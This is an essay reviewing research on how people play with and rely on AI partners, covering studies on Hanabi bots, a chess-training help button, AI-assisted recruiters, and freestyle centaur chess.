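If people disliked their partner in 2021 because they could not understand it, they should like a learned agent that they can understand. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested this with 241 participants in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each participant played four games with each of two bots, without knowing which bots they were. The first game with each was for practice. The study used eight bots, including SmartBot, Other-Play, three levels of Off-Belief agent and one that moved at random. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score. They rated each bot they played with on six questions about teamwork, understanding, trust and predictability, and the researchers added up the answers to get a teamwork rating.

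Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings and scored better with people than Other-Play did. The level 4 agent averaged 24.2 points in games with copies of itself, more than any other bot in the experiment, so a learned agent can be both very strong and well liked. The researchers conclude that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one, which their first experiment had left open.

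A plausible reason is the way these agents learn. A player who takes a level 1 agent's hint at face value will not be misled, and the higher levels add only inferences that follow from sensible play. Fukushima and colleagues found that from level 1 to level 5, Off-Belief agents relied increasingly on what hints implied, until they did so almost as much as human pairs. But the 2025 experiment did not vary how easy an agent was to understand while holding its other qualities fixed, so the higher scores may account for some of the higher ratings.

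Other-Play and SmartBot received comparable ratings in 2025, unlike in 2021. The choice of participants may explain the change, since about two-thirds counted as experts in 2021, while only 93 of the 241 in 2025 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, and many had never played. Novices in 2021 had also rated the two programs about equally.

The researchers then asked which properties of a bot predict its rating. They measured most of these properties in games between programs, so developers could use the measures in training without recruiting people. The correlations below leave out the random bot, which was an outlier on many measures.

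| Property of the bot | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How closely one partner's move depends on the other's last move | 0.33, with the best ratings at middling values |
| Variety of its actions | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained copies | 0.23 |
| Score with the human participant | 0.20 |
| Score with itself | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of program | 0.05, within chance |
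| How often it discards a card it knows to be playable | −0.20 |

An agent's score with a participant explains only about 4% of the variation in ratings, and the best predictor explains only about 11%. Other-Play and a similar agent, Any-Play, were the best at playing with other kinds of program, but people rated both low, so that skill would have been a poor basis for choosing a partner for people.

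The correlations for individual properties deserve caution because the experiment had 241 participants but only seven bots besides the random one, and those seven differed in many ways at once. For example, Siu and colleagues estimate that a bot's rating falls by 9 points out of 35 for each extra percentage point of turns on which it discards a playable card. None of the seven did so on more than about 0.5% of turns, so the estimate extends well beyond what participants saw.

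A button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" gave more direct evidence. Participants could press it whenever they liked, knowing that it would not affect the bot. In 43% of complaints about a card the bot had played, the bot had enough information to tell that the card could not go on any stack. In 13% of complaints about a discard, it had enough information to tell that the card was playable. These mistakes each occur on the order of 1% of turns or less in games between programs, so people evidently notice them.

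The remaining 57% of complaints about plays and 87% of complaints about discards were about other moves. Some of these moves may have been bad in less obvious ways, and others may have been good moves that the participant did not understand. The button presses cannot distinguish the two, because they show only that a move seemed wrong to the participant.

### A human partner for comparison

Neither experiment included human partners. Attig and colleagues included them in the Hanabi part of their 2026 questionnaire study. Each of 94 students played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. The students found out whether their partner had been a person or a program only after playing, just before filling in the questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated cooperativity at 4.1 for the human partners, 3.7 for Piers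 and 2.4 for Rainbow.

Piers was rated close to the human partners, and on a second scale, which measured whether the pair had felt like a team, the difference between them could have been due to chance. The students evidently did not object to programs as such. But Rainbow is a poor test of how people respond to a superhuman partner. It had learned Hanabi by playing only with Piers, and agents trained with a single partner typically make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else. Its low rating could be due to moves that were hard to understand, moves that were bad, or both.

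The students rated their own contribution about the same with every partner (4.5 with people, 4.7 with Piers and 4.6 with Rainbow). If these ratings are accurate, the students tried just as hard with the partner they disliked, unlike some participants in 2021, who had stopped trying. But Attig and colleagues suspect that people describe themselves as cooperative whatever happens. If so, asking players about their own effort detects disengagement no better than asking about workload.

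### Resistance to skill, or a sound judgement of a partner

Other-Play, the partner that players turned down in the 2021 experiment, was not superhuman in any useful sense. No one has shown that it outscores the best human pairs. It averages about 24.1 points with a copy of itself, compared with 17 for human pairs on one online platform in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) and 18.5 in the games between people that Fukushima and colleagues analysed. But the human averages are for ordinary players, and they depend on which games researchers count, because people often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

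Other-Play lost most of its advantage when it played with people instead of copies of itself. In an early test by its designers, it averaged 15.8 points with human partners, though only a few people took part and they played only two decks. Rule-based agents had averaged about 15 in larger studies. Judging by the scores, then, a participant who concluded that Other-Play was no better a partner than SmartBot was right.

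People's plays fail more often when they misread a partner. Fukushima and colleagues also analysed games that 228 people had played with one of three rule-based bots. Two of the bots chose their hints by considering how the human would interpret them, and the third, called Outer, did not. People took similar risks with all three, judged by the literal content of the hints, but their plays failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, compared with 14.4% and 17.6% with the other two. Two enthusiasts made more than half of the plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same people's games with different bots.

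The danger was greatest when people acted on a hint immediately. When a player responded to a hint by playing a card on her next move, the play failed about 8% of the time with the two bots that considered her likely interpretation, and 31% of the time with Outer. People also seem to have found meaning where there was none. When they played a card that no hint had pointed to, the play failed 84% of the time, compared with the 72% expected from the visible cards and literal hints. Between human partners, such plays failed only 22% of the time. One likely explanation is that people applied conventions that work with other people to bots that did not use them. They would have lost fewer cards if they had resisted a bot like Outer by giving its hints less weight.

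Skill and legibility need not conflict. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built a Hanabi agent that weighs the value of each move against how likely a person would be to make it. During training it prefers the move a with the highest

Q(a) + λ log π(a)

where Q(a) is the expected score after the move, π(a) is the probability that a model of human play gives to it, and λ sets how strongly the agent keeps to human habits. If two moves are almost equally good, the agent takes the more human one. If a human move would be a serious mistake, the difference in Q outweighs the habit. With strangers of varied skill and no warm-up games, this agent outscored human experts who played with the same kind of partners. It was better than expert people at the task for which Other-Play was designed.

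Hanabi players thus resist mostly because the agent is a poor partner, and they resist less when it is easier to play with. Similarly, players of Honor of Kings preferred agents that helped them. The main exception is the players who gave up. A player who stops interpreting her partner's hints also stops learning which of them are reliable, so a bad early impression can last even if many of the later hints are good. Three games with an agent leave little time to recover from that, and neither experiment by Siu and colleagues followed players for longer.

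## The view that players hand over too much

The people who resisted their Hanabi partners played only a few games with them. By contrast, chess-club members who had an AI helper for 12 weeks asked it for more and more moves, although they told the researchers that overusing it would hurt their learning.

Results like this support the worry that people hand over too much to a strong helper. The better the helper, the less a player gains by thinking for herself. Even a diligent player who judges the helper's quality correctly has less reason to check its moves as they improve, so she is less likely to notice the rare bad one. She may keep relying on the helper even if she knows it will harm her own play, because the good move is available now and the harm comes later.

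### A button that revealed the best move

The chess experiment in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) had 216 participants, according to Glessmer's summary of the paper, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025) on how Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders*. All had at least a year of chess training, and about half were 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

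The students practised at home on a program built for the experiment and continued their usual training with a coach. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' page about the program, students played against an engine set to their own level. At critical moments, an alert signalled that the position contained a best move but didn't reveal it. After the student moved, the program either confirmed that she had found it or showed her the move she had missed and explained why it mattered.

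Every student received these alerts. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button they could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it, and a suggested continuation.

After 12 weeks, the students without the button had improved by 64% and those with it by 30%. The students with the button had played better during practice, but by the end the others were playing about as well without it. In tests without AI help, the students who had practiced with the button available did substantially worse, according to Poulidis's account in INSEAD Knowledge, *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton, which interviewed Hamsa Bastani, reports that the gap remained in follow-up tests weeks after the training.

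The researchers do not name the score behind the two percentages in their public summaries, so it is unclear how many extra games a 64% improvement would win. The comparison between the groups is still sound, because students were randomly assigned to have the button or not. Glessmer adds that both groups learned more than students who had not used the program, which suggests that the button slowed learning without stopping it. That comparison is weaker, because students who volunteer for 12 weeks of extra practice are probably keener than those who don't.

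### Students who saw it happening

Students with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game in the last. Knowledge at Wharton reports a final rate of one request every three to four moves, which matches the 11 presses if a typical game lasted about 40 moves.

The students with the button knew that using it had drawbacks. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," and many said that pressing it made them feel they had achieved less. As a group, they completed 24% fewer practice games than the other students. When asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of them chose training with no tips, more than chose any other kind.

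A student may want fewer options even though she could ignore a button she dislikes. Fudenberg and Levine (2026) offer an explanation in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, which models junior researchers who can use AI. An extra option ordinarily cannot make anyone worse off, but it can when its immediate payoff is tempting and resisting it takes effort, even if the person never uses it. A chess student who thinks through a hard position with the button beside her has to find the move and also keep herself from pressing the button.

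The rise in requests is less conclusive than the difference in learning, because the researchers did not vary how long students had been using the button. The rise could reflect growing dependence or boredom after two months of practice. The program also had a leaderboard that ranked students on their engagement and performance. If assisted games counted, some students may have pressed the button to raise their rank.

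Advanced chess students asked for too much help, just as beginners did, whereas experienced Hanabi players had been the quickest to reject an odd partner. Motivation protected students only partly. Poulidis measured it by the hours per week that students had spent on chess before the experiment, while Knowledge at Wharton describes the motivated students as those who enjoyed the game. These are different, since a child may spend many hours on chess because a parent insists. By either description, even the most motivated students learned less with the button than without it.

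### Why help within reach did the harm

The harm came from requests in positions that were hard for a student but still within her ability. Requests in very easy or very difficult positions made little difference. She would have found the move anyway in an easy position, and probably could not have found it in a very difficult one. In positions of intermediate difficulty, she improves by looking for the move, getting it wrong and finding out why.

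The program also showed best moves to students without the button, but only after they had committed to their own. Having just compared several moves, they could see where their reasoning had failed. A student who pressed the button first received the same information without having made a mistake to correct.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the button did harm, because the researchers randomly assigned the button but the students chose when to press it. Students who often asked for help with manageable positions may have differed in other ways from those who asked only when they were lost.

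Playing fewer games also contributed. If improvement were proportional to the number of practice games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced the gain from 64% to about 49%. On that rough assumption, more than half of the gap would still come from what students did within each game.

Help on request need not have this effect. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, cites earlier work in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to ask for its help. It distinguishes help that replaces the thinking a person needs to do to learn from help that does not. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that AI can improve people's writing while reducing their effort, so less effort does not always mean less learning. The chess button was especially harmful because it gave a student the whole answer they were practising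 how to find.

### How a better helper can lead to worse decisions

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua models the same worry mathematically. A recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good or bad, and an AI system gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The number a measures the system's precision. When a = 1 the scores are random, and as a grows, good candidates score closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0.

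If a share p of all candidates are good, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

P = p·sᵃ⁻¹ ÷ (p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹)

The recruiter can now accept the AI's verdict or examine the candidate herself. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. In the model, examining the candidate always leads to the correct decision but takes effort C, which is less than ½, so it is worth 1 − C. Accepting the verdict is worth the probability that it is right, which is the larger of P and 1 − P. She therefore examines the candidate only when P lies between C and 1 − C, where the AI is unsure.

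A more precise AI gives fewer uncertain verdicts, so the player examines fewer candidates. Some of the verdicts she accepts are wrong, and she no longer catches them. The table shows this effect for C = 0.1 and equal numbers of good and bad candidates.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates she examines | Accuracy of her decisions | Accuracy minus the cost of her effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
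| 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
| 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

Improving the AI from 75% to 87.5% makes the recruiter's decisions slightly worse, and they recover only when the AI is nearly perfect. But the last column rises all the way down, so she is always better off with the better AI. She makes a few more mistakes and saves a lot of work. People who depend on her decisions and don't share the effort, such as her employer, lose out.

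Dell'Acqua also proves that, in this model, a recruiter who underrates the AI makes more accurate decisions, because her doubts lead her to examine more candidates. That would make some of the resistance in Hanabi look useful. But the result depends on the assumption that effort always leads to the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model leaves out cases where the machine is more accurate than the person and the person may override a correct verdict. He argues that the basic conflict remains even if effort only improves the recruiter's accuracy.

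### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each 44 job applications. They had to pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. He could check their answers because the applications came from real people who had taken an international skills test. He randomly assigned recruiters to an AI that was right always, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time, or to no AI. The instructions told them how accurate their AI was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the other 32 counted. Each could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

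The results below adjust for differences between the recruiters in each group. The final score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so a confident correct decision earns 10 and a confident wrong one earns 1.

| AI | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Score, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
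| 85% accurate | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Always right | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often and spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. It is less clear whether they also made worse decisions. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and the difference in the score that includes confidence is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

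Retellings have overstated the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick in which recruiters with high-quality AI make worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's data, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI.

The better AI also did not clearly make its users less attentive. They spent about as long on each application as recruiters without AI, and the difference of 1.4 seconds is within chance. The weaker AI, however, made its users take ten seconds longer. The model does not predict this, because in it recruiters work hardest when they have no useful help and work less as the help improves. Perhaps the weaker AI's recommendations differed more often from its users' own judgments, and they stopped to think about why. They seem to have spent the extra time weighing what they had already read,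 since they did not open significantly more sections of the applications.

Because each decision was a yes or a no, a recruiter who rejected the AI's recommendation was right whenever the AI was wrong. The averages in the table therefore imply rough rates for both kinds of error. With the 85% AI, recruiters followed about half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 22% of the right ones. With the 75% AI, they followed only about 5% of the wrong ones and rejected about 31% of the right ones. The 5% seems too low for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so these rates are only rough. They still support Dell'Acqua's claim that people catch fewer of a better system's mistakes.

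However, they also show that the recruiters' main problem was rejecting good advice. In every 100 decisions with the AI that was 85% accurate, recruiters got about 18 wrong by rejecting good advice and only about 7 wrong by accepting bad advice. Collins points out that they would have scored 85% by simply following the AI. Even recruiters with the perfect AI overrode it so often that they did no better than 85%. He concludes that the recruiters deferred too little.

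Experienced recruiters relied more on their own judgement than inexperienced ones did, so they gained more from the 75% AI and less from the perfect one. Stronger players in the chess experiment did not show this independence. This may be because chess players have long known that engines beat them, while recruiters have no comparable reason to think that software is better than they are at spotting a mathematician.

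Collins also questions the comparison because the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers. The better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded to the praise rather than the accuracy. If so, a more modest description might have kept the users of the better AI alert.

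### A stronger teammate and a weaker team

Dell'Acqua's video game study supports a different conclusion from his recruiter study, though the two are sometimes grouped together. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) put automated players into teams playing Dash and Dine, a cooperative game in Super Mario Party on the Nintendo Switch. Players collect the ingredients for a recipe. According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024), 110 pairs of people played 12 rounds each. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some pairs with an automated player. Over the next six rounds, these teams collected on average three fewer ingredients than the pairs that stayed together.

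The automated player was better at the game than the people it replaced, yet the teams did worse and more often failed to coordinate. The drop was largest soon after the change and in teams of low or medium skill.

Part of the loss may come from losing a familiar partner. Two people who have played six rounds together have probably worked out who fetches what, and any newcomer would upset that. The researchers anticipated this problem and, according to an earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI*, also brought new human players into some teams. However, the figure of three ingredients compares the automated teams only with pairs that had not changed.

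One possible cause is that the remaining player handed over too much, leaving the work to her stronger partner. But Dell'Acqua cites the experiment for the opposite idea, that people may try less hard beside a machine because they mistrust it. Some Hanabi players in the 2021 experiment did this. The results may look the same whether a person stopped trying out of mistrust or because her partner seemed to have everything under control, so a fall in effort or teamwork does not by itself show too much deference.

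### Following advice against one's own judgement

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) provides clearer experimental evidence of over-reliance. Participants received advice in an uncertain situation, with money at stake for themselves and others. Merely knowing that the advice came from an AI led them to follow it too often, even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. This frequently left them worse off and also harmed third parties.

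Following advice against one's own first opinion can be sensible, since a good adviser should sometimes change a person's mind. It counts as over-reliance here because the participants had other information that should have warned them. The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model defers because she knows that the AI is accurate, whereas Klingbeil and colleagues' participants deferred because of a label, which would make people follow a bad system as readily as a good one. In Hanabi, by contrast, players who did not know which program they were playing with rejected one after a few confusing games. A label may matter most before people have seen how well the adviser performs.

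### Asking in practice and deferring in play

Of these systems, only the chess helper was probably superhuman. The researchers' public accounts do not name the engine behind the tips, but ordinary chess engines are far stronger than any person. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) lists Stockfish, the engine that analyses games on the website Lichess, at 3,641 Elo. The opponent in the students' practice games was much weaker because the program matched it to each student.

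Dell'Acqua's better AI beat the average recruiter at the task in his study, and the AI that played Super Mario beat the participants it replaced, but no one tested either against the best people. The advice in Klingbeil and colleagues' experiment was sometimes plainly bad. These three studies may still offer some evidence of how people behave with helpers, but they cannot show what happens when the helper is better than everyone.

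In Dell'Acqua's model, laziness leads to worse decisions because the recruiter would have found the right answer if she had tried. But a club player who thinks for ten minutes will hardly ever find a better move than a superhuman engine's. If she only wants to win the current game, she loses almost nothing by taking the engine's move every time.

For the same reason, the chess students hardly over-relied in the strict sense of following wrong advice. Poulidis and his colleagues use the word to mean taking more help than is good for one's learning. The purpose of a practice game is the effort of finding moves, so a student who skips that effort has wasted her time even if she wins, whereas a centaur player in a tournament is there to play well with the engine's help. The figures of 30% and 64% measure how well students played once the help was gone, so they are weak evidence of how well a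 person and an engine play together.

Learning less chess matters for joint play mainly if the player has to act alone or notice a mistake. A student who has learned less is presumably worse at both, but the researchers tested only playing alone. The students' requests also do not show whether they still judged the moves they were given. The researchers could have tested this by planting a few bad moves among the good ones and comparing how many the students accepted in the first and twelfth weeks.

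## The view that the stronger machine should simply be followed

A player in a tournament that allows engines, unlike a student at practice, wants only the best move, whoever finds it. If the engine finds it more often than she does, she will usually do worse by replacing its choice with her own. People who argue for following a superhuman agent therefore deny that deference is an error, because a player who knew how often she and the engine were right would choose to defer.

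For ordinary players, this argument applied long before machines could beat champions. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins reports Kasparov's estimate that by 1977 computers played better than all but the top 5% of people. Kasparov was world champion while computers caught up with the best players, and he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. He is the best-known critic of simply following the machine. He thinks even a weak player can improve a strong machine's play if she has a good way of working with it. Since 1998, chess players have held events where people may consult engines during the game, and the results are relevant to both views.

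### What overruling costs

Suppose each of 100 positions has one right move. The agent finds it in 98 positions, the player finds it in 70, and both find it in 69. That leaves 29 positions where only the agent is right, one where only the player is right, and one where both are wrong. The player's result depends on what she does in the 30 positions where only she or only the agent is right.

| What the player does in those 30 positions | Right moves out of 100 |
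|---|---|
| Always follows the agent | 98 |
| Overrules it only when she is right | 99 |
| Catches its error, but also rejects three of its right moves | 96 |
| Overrules it half the time, at random | About 84 |
| Always plays her own move | 70 |

Perfect judgement would gain her one position in 100, while random overruling would lose her 14. In general, if she overrules the agent with probability c where only she is right, and with probability h where only the agent is right, she gets

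98 + c − 29h

positions right. She gains only if c is greater than 29h. Even if she never misses the agent's error, she must wrongly reject fewer than one in 29 of the right moves she disagrees with.

The same condition determines how much evidence she needs to justify overruling the agent. When she knows only that one of them is right, the odds are 29 to 1 in the agent's favour, so she needs a sign that is more than 29 times as likely to appear when the agent is wrong as when it is right. A feeling that a move looks ugly is very unlikely to be that reliable, but a forced checkmate that she can verify herself would be.

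The calculation counts all errors equally. If the agent's one error would lose five pawns' worth of advantage, and each wrong overruling would lose a tenth of a pawn, the player would gain even by overruling the agent in all 30 positions, because she would save five pawns and lose 2.9. But this example favors overruling, because a superhuman engine seldom makes a mistake that large, and a club player's own move often loses much more than a tenth of a pawn.

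Experiments outside games suggest that people get worse results when they overrule better systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. Adding people usually made the result worse when the AI was better than they were, but the combination tended to beat both when the people were better. The losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed more promise.

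These averages support following the machine, with some reservations. An AI system can beat the participants in an experiment without being superhuman, and most participants had little practice working with it. The human-AI combinations included both people who overruled the AI too often and people who followed bad advice, so the average does not show which error did more damage. The results are also consistent with the behaviour of Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who often overrode even a perfect AI, and with the fall in Honor of Kings win rates as humans replaced agents.

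In the calculation, the player can only compare her own first choice with the agent's, but in practice she can also examine the agent's move, try replies to it and consult a second engine. Spotting a bad move is often easier than finding a good one, so a player who would find 70 right moves on her own may judge proposed moves better than that figure suggests. Kasparov's claim about process depends on this possibility.

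### From León to freestyle chess

In a 2010 essay, Kasparov describes proposing that people and computers play chess as partners. In 1998 he played such a match, called Advanced Chess, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a computer running a chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games. Kasparov found that he no longer had to worry about tactical blunders, so he could concentrate on strategy. But the players had little time to consult their machines, and he thought the games were far from perfect.

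Kasparov beat Topalov 4–0 without computers, then drew 3–3 with him a month later when both could use them. He concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to be sure, but his explanation is plausible, because an engine that catches both players' blunders gives more help to the player who makes more of them. The programs were not yet clearly superhuman. As late as 2003, Kasparov drew matches against two of the best, which were running on large servers.

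Kasparov writes that contests between people and machines held little interest after 2004 because the computers had become too good. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. It was the first of eight that the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and a German computer-chess magazine sponsored up to 2008.

The chess supercomputer Hydra was one of the favourites, and two Hydra machines competed without human partners. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both were eliminated before the quarter-finals, although they ran on 16 and 32 processors. The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who played as ZackS. Their American ratings were 1685 and about 1390, typical of ordinary club players. Using three home computers, they beat teams that included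 grandmasters.

Kasparov concluded from this result that a weak human with a machine and a good process had beaten a strong computer playing alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The tournament supports the first part of this claim better than the second. Several mixed teams did better than the supercomputers, but the evidence about process comes from one pair of amateurs. According to their own account in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and his helper in the final with one win and three draws, so a single lost game could have changed the lesson.

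They were not simply lucky, since they shared third place in the fourth event, playing under another name. But they failed to qualify for the final of the second event. ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* reports that in the last round of that event, Stephen left the engine Shredder to play alone, using an opening book he had prepared.

Cramton and Stephen were weak players without a computer, but they were well prepared for computer-assisted chess. Stephen had a master's degree in statistics and worked as a database administrator. He had run hundreds of engine games to test the opening they used in their one win in the final.

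### How the winners used their engines

Cramton and Stephen first chose a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. They then explored different lines separately. When one of them found something promising, they examined it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew which kinds of position each engine evaluated poorly. They also looked for consequences that an engine would miss because they lay just beyond its search depth, a weakness known as the horizon effect.

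In the game that decided the final, their preparation probably mattered more than any overruling. They picked an opening they expected Dobrov not to know well. The rules added time for each move, so after 16 moves they had two minutes more than at the start, while he had used several minutes. Two moves later, Stephen thought Dobrov's position might already be lost in practice.

The two men overruled the engines at move 23. Nearly all the engines preferred a quiet pawn move, but the men played a queen move that they expected to drive Dobrov's queen to a worse square. Dobrov's queen did move, and the men played the engines' pawn move one turn later.

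Much of the time, the pair were choosing between engines, which is much safer than replacing an engine's move with one's own. Suppose that two engines are each right in 98 positions out of 100 and are never wrong in the same one. They disagree in four positions, and one of them is right each time. A player who chooses between them by coin toss still gets 98 right on average. If she chooses correctly three times in four, she gets 99, and if she always chooses correctly, she gets all 100.

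She therefore needs very little chess skill to benefit from the method. It becomes risky when one engine is clearly worse. If the second engine is right in only 90 positions, the two disagree in 12, and choosing between them by coin toss gets 94 right, four fewer than following the better engine. The method also helps less when the engines make mistakes in the same positions. Kasparov and those who would follow the machine may both be right about 2005, because the winners generally deferred to engines but used their own judgement to decide which engine to trust.

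Other successful players described their role differently. Nickel (2006), in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, quotes the winners of the fourth event, Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek, both much stronger players than the amateurs of 2005. They credited their win to knowing the engines' strengths and weaknesses, and to Chytilek's "consistent (but responsible) opposition to engines". Chytilek tried to keep the positions confusing, presumably because such positions were harder for opponents who relied on their engines.

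Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician and club player who came second, ran two copies of the same engine. One searched deeply for the best move, and the other listed up to four alternatives, so he could see how much choice a position offered. He had earlier used a different engine for an aggressive second opinion, but dropped it for the final to keep things simple. Nielsen believed that a centaur needed adequate hardware, practice with engines, good openings and some understanding of chess, and that weakness in any of these could be fatal. He also doubted he would have had much chance in the final without the faster computer that the developer of the engine Rybka had lent him.

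### How engines alone caught up

Nielsen argued that centaurs had an advantage because only two engines playing alone reached the ten-team final of the fourth event, although such entries made up 30% to 50% of the preliminary field. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the finalists had been drawn at random, two or fewer would have been engines 38% of the time with a field of 30% engines, and about 5% of the time with a field of 50% engines.

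The two engines also did well in the final, sharing third place with two other teams. One, which had won the preliminary tournament, would have tied for first if it had won its last game instead of losing to Nielsen. The other did not lose a game in the final. Another finalist, who had started as a centaur, scored two points from six games and then let his engine play alone, which scored one and a half from the last three. The International Master Jörg Blauert, who probably contributed more of his own ideas than anyone else, kept running short of time and finished among the bottom four.

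More computing power did not guarantee success. In *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel reports that a computer with 32 processors came sixth, while Rybka's author and his wife, both International Masters, won the event.

Tournament places depend on a few games, so the quality of the moves is a better guide. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used Rybka to evaluate the moves available in each position of 129 games from three freestyle finals, and in games that leading engines had played alone. They then used a statistical model to estimate the rating of a player who would choose moves of that quality. The ranges below are their 95% intervals. The last column leaves out moves after move 60 because the engines' games were much longer.

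| Players | Estimated rating | Range | Rating up to move 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 2954–3016 | 3056 |
| Freestyle teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3078–3133 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3062–3105 | 3096 |

The teams' lead of 121 Elo points over the engines of their time corresponds to a score of about 67%. Up to move 60, the lead is 56 points, which corresponds to a score of about 58%. Against the engines of 2013, the lead is too small to distinguish from chance.

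People thus seem to have improved on the best engines of 2007–08, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from their judgement. Each engine playing alone used one processor core of an ordinary computer, while some freestyle teams had several machines. Using Rybka as the judge may also have helped the teams, because many of them used earlier versions of it. The engines did, however, have more time for their moves.

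Regan repeated the comparison in the web study *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, but used the engine Stockfish to evaluate the moves. The study ranked 850 performances by freestyle teams alongside 849 by computers from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's top-rated move, but slightly less than half of the top places for average error size.

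The two rankings probably differ because the freestyle games were more forcing, meaning that more of their positions had only one good move. Regan and colleagues estimated that a player rated 3050 would choose the engine's first choice 65.0% of the time in positions from freestyle games and 59.5% of the time in those from engine games. Teams could therefore match Stockfish more often without playing better. Unlike a simple count of matching moves, the rating model adjusts for this difference.

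The forcing games do show that people changed how the engines played. Engines left alone tended to wait and keep their options open, while the same kinds of engine reached a crisis sooner when people were in charge.

Teams using 2008 engines unsurprisingly barely outplayed 2013 engines, but this does not show what a person could add to a 2013 engine. To examine that, Regan and colleagues looked at a 2014 freestyle event. In a preliminary analysis, people still made the games more forcing, but the play was no longer clearly better than that of engines alone.

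### Good centaurs who are not good chess players

If people improve an engine by understanding chess better than it does in some positions, stronger players should do better in centaur chess, where a person and an engine play as a team. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested this by following 112 players through three kinds of tournament up to 2017. In conventional games, the players had no help. In centaur games, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine games, they chose and adjusted the engine beforehand, and it then played alone. The engines' average rating was 3155, well above any human's.

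In conventional games, a player whose rating was 183 points higher had about a 22 percentage point higher chance of winning. In centaur games, a higher chess rating did not measurably raise the chance of winning, and it reduced the chance of losing only slightly. The engine's rating made no measurable difference either. But players with better results in earlier centaur games continued to do better, and a typical difference in this record corresponded to a difference of about 7.6 percentage points in the chance of winning.

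The researchers found background information on 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten had studied computing or data science and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their ratings averaged 1994, which is below expert level.

This supports Kasparov's claim about process better than the 2005 tournament does. It comes from 905 centaur games instead of one event, and it shows a lasting difference between people that chess ability does not explain. It also counts against the idea that a strong player should rely on her own sense of the position when she disagrees with an engine. If that were the main way people helped, grandmasters would have done better than programmers.

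The study does not establish what the successful players were doing. Krakowski and colleagues suggest that they were good at selecting and adjusting engines and at exploiting weaknesses in their opponents' engines. They could also have had faster computers or better opening books, and either would give them a lasting advantage even if they never overruled an engine. Players chose whether to enter these events, so the best grandmasters may have stayed away. The researchers found the same pattern in the years from 2005 to 2008, when centaur players were still about as strong as conventional ones.

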